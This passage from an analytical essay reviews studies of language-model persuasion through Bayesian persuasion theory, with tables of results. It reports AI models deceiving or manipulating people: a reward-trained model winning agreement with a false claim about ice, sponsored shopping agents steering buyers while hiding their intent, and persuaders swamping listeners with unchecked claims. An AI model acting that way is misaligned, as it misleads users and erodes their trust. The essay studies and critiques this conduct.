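| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The last two rows show the effect of reinforcement learning. Cheng and You trained the smallest model on about 2,700 claims, with the receiver's change of rating as the reward, and two standard training methods gave the same average gains. The trained model also did better against receivers it hadn't trained with. Over three rounds, its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral-7B, and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its gain was still less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's. The choice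 of receiver mattered more than the training. Before training, the small model gained 1.21 from a single message to Mistral-7B, about five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained from one message to Llama-3.1-8B.

In these games, both the sender and the receiver are language models, and nothing commits the sender to a signaling scheme. The sender's prompt states that it knows the true state of the world, but gives it only a claim to defend. The truth of the claim never varies, so there is no signal in the technical sense. The receiver's prompt warns that the sender is strategic but also says that the sender uses information "objectively", which no step in the game checks. In one published transcript, DeepSeek-R1 supports its case with several exact percentages and an unnamed university study, and the receiver accepts them all.

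The gains also seem too large to be the result of Bayesian persuasion. Suppose a rational receiver's rating is her expected position on the scale, rounded to the nearest whole number. A sender can exploit the rounding, as the prosecutor exploits the judge's threshold, but no signal can raise her average rating by a full point. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points over three rounds against Llama-3.1-8B and 1.81 against Mistral-7B. Either these receivers started out too sceptical of most of the claims, or they didn't discount arguments from a sender that would have defended the claim regardless.

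One example from the training results makes the second explanation more plausible. The claim was that ice melts when sufficiently heated, and the receiver began "somewhat neutral" about it. The untrained model explained the claim briefly and correctly, and the receiver stayed neutral. After training, the model wrote a much longer message that wrongly stated that the melting point rises as the ice gets warmer, and the receiver then leaned towards agreeing.

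Cheng and You used people only as judges. Forty-five participants read transcripts between DeepSeek-R1 and the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, and rated whether the receiver's changes of mind looked reasonable. They approved of the direction of the change in 77 percent of cases after the first round and 85 percent after the third. That supports using Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in for a person, though it was the hardest of the three receivers to persuade, and the participants didn't rate the other two.

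Cheng and You report that larger models' messages became less alike from round to round, and they treat this as evidence that the models were strategically adapting what they disclosed. I don't find this convincing, because two differently worded messages can carry the same information. A better test would vary the facts given to the sender and measure how its messages changed.

### Announcing how often one lies

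He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to supply the missing commitment through the conversation by having the persuader describe its own honesty as part of the message. A car dealer might tell a buyer that if the car were bad, he would have an 80 percent chance of lying about it and a 20 percent chance of admitting it.

Suppose 40 percent of a dealer's cars are good, and a buyer will buy a car if she thinks the chance that it is good is at least 45 percent. The dealer announces that he calls all the good cars good, along with 80 percent of the bad ones. If she believes him, hearing "this car is good" raises her estimate to 0.4/0.88, or about 45.5 percent, and she buys. But a dealer who calls every car good can make the same announcement, and then her estimate should stay at 40 percent. Nothing in the experiment makes the announced rate true, so in the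 theory's terms the announcement is cheap talk about a signal. He et al. acknowledge this by calling their method a rhetorical tactic that uses the logic of Bayesian persuasion. They contrast it with an earlier method by Li et al., which wrote the sender's scheme directly into the receiver's prompt.

They tested two ways of stating the signal. The semi-formal version mixes ordinary sentences with calculations of probabilities and expected payoffs. The other makes the same case in everyday language without arithmetic. Eight models served as persuader and five as receiver, over 100 scenarios in which the receiver would narrowly refuse without further information. The table shows how often the receiver accepted.

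| Persuader's method | Explicit set-up | Scenario only |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with calculations | 82% | 82% |
| Bayesian, in everyday language | 77% | 92% |
| Ordinary persuasion | 59% | 79% |
| Ordinary persuasion with a prescribed strategy | 60% | 80% |

The large differences in the first column come from an unfair comparison, because in the explicit set-up the Bayesian persuaders saw the receiver's priors and payoffs while the ordinary ones saw only the story. When every persuader saw only the story, the version with calculations barely beat ordinary persuasion, but the everyday version still led by at least 12 points.

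He and colleagues also removed parts of DeepSeek-V3.1's messages to find out which ones mattered. The statement about honesty, which stands in for commitment, added little. Removing it lowered the success rate from 98 to 95 percent in the version with calculations and by about five percentage points in the everyday version. Removing the calculation of beliefs and payoffs from the version with calculations lowered the rate to 88 percent.

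Fine-tuning on about 1,700 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1 helped small models a great deal where they had room to improve. In the explicit set-up with calculations, the success rate of Qwen3-0.6B rose from 51 to 95 percent, and that of the larger Qwen3-4B rose from 90 to 98. With everyday language and only the scenario, the smaller model started at 90 percent and rose to 93. These rates depend on the receiver, since small receivers tended to accept without much reasoning.

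People again served only as judges. Twenty-five volunteers with a background in AI research compared pairs of messages on qualities such as credibility and logic. He and colleagues report that the two Bayesian methods together won 398 preferences and the two ordinary methods 227. However, one of the five pairings set the two Bayesian methods against each other, so every vote in it counted for a Bayesian method. If each pairing received the same number of votes, that pairing accounts for 125 of the 398, and the other four split 273 to 227, or about 55% to 45%. Several volunteers said they hadn't checked the calculations but that the numbers made the message "look very reasonable". Unlike a Bayesian receiver, these volunteers were responding to the presence of numbers rather than to what the numbers implied.

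### When the rules supply the commitment

Some language models can solve persuasion problems when the rules of the game enforce commitment. In the tests for their bargaining account, Lin and colleagues found that answers from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the known solutions at 0.89 and 0.85, while those from three chat models correlated at only 0.28 to 0.49.

In a repeated persuasion game where one side always proposed the signal, o3 as proposer averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67, the payoff a sender with full commitment should get. When the two sides took turns proposing, the average fell to 0.49. This was fairer, since an equal split would have given 0.33, but it still favoured whoever made the final offer. All the players were models, and the prompt laid out the payoffs. These results show that a reasoning model can work out a good signal from a full description of the game, but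 not that it would look for one in an ordinary conversation.

### Choosing facts for a particular listener

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best isolates selective disclosure. A persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about. The target lacks four of the nine facts about these effects. It would choose the persuader's proposal if it learned a certain two of them, but a different proposal if it learned all four. In one game about AI policy, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. It wins by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C reduces safety, which the target values. If the persuader also describes B, the target chooses B.

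The first target was a program that always picked the best proposal given its information, so rhetoric had no effect on it. In half of the games, the persuader could see the target's information and preferences, and in the other half it had to ask for them.

| Persuader | Success when it sees the target's knowledge and values | Success when it has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

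Random disclosure would succeed at most about 10 percent of the time. When o3 had to question the receiver, it asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts, 5.3 per game compared with 2.5. This strategy loses because the full truth favours someone else's proposal. o3 could therefore select information well when its prompt described the receiver, but otherwise it didn't find out what it needed to know. Moore and colleagues caution that the failure may come from weak planning over several steps. They used the April 2025 version of o3, and later models may do better.

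The program was rational only in a limited sense. It took every disclosure at face value and did not account for why the persuader had left out proposal B. A sceptical receiver, of the kind that makes verifiable disclosure unravel, would have inferred something from the omission. The persuader also did not commit to a disclosure rule in advance, since it had all the facts before it chose what to say.

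Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people who were paid to act on assigned values. When persuaders had to ask about the target's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for human persuaders. The sample was small because the researchers dropped 182 of 413 games in which the target's first choice didn't match the assigned values. In a third experiment, people acted on their own views, and o3 again did better than human persuaders. In both experiments, its advantage was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values. Still, o3 could persuade people even though it had done no better than chance against the program, which suggests that it relied on rhetoric or on people volunteering what they wanted.

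### Out-arguing experts

Trials with more participants measure this broader ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

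| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

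The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

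This looks like persuasion by information, but it differs from the kind in the theory because the persuaders had made no commitment and could state falsehoods, which the theory rules out. Even if every claim had been true, a rational listener would have discounted 37 favourable facts from a source with thousands to choose from. Receivers in the urn experiments did discount selected evidence, but not by enough.

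When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion by giving participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. A few months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

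### Steering shoppers

A shopping assistant that earns money from some products is closer to the sender in the theory, because its operator fixes its instructions before any customer arrives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chat agent. They had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so shoppers who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

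In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 22 percent of shoppers chose a sponsored book when a search engine placed those books prominently, and 61 percent did when an agent tried to persuade them. Adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the agent's rate, which was 55.5 percent with the label. The rate was 40.7 percent when the agent was instructed to conceal its intent, and fewer than one in ten shoppers detected the concealed persuasion.

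These agents met half of the commitment condition because their instructions stayed fixed, but the shoppers didn't know those instructions and so couldn't discount the recommendations as a Bayesian buyer would. The label showed which books had a sponsor, but not how hard the agent would push them or which facts about the other books it would leave out.
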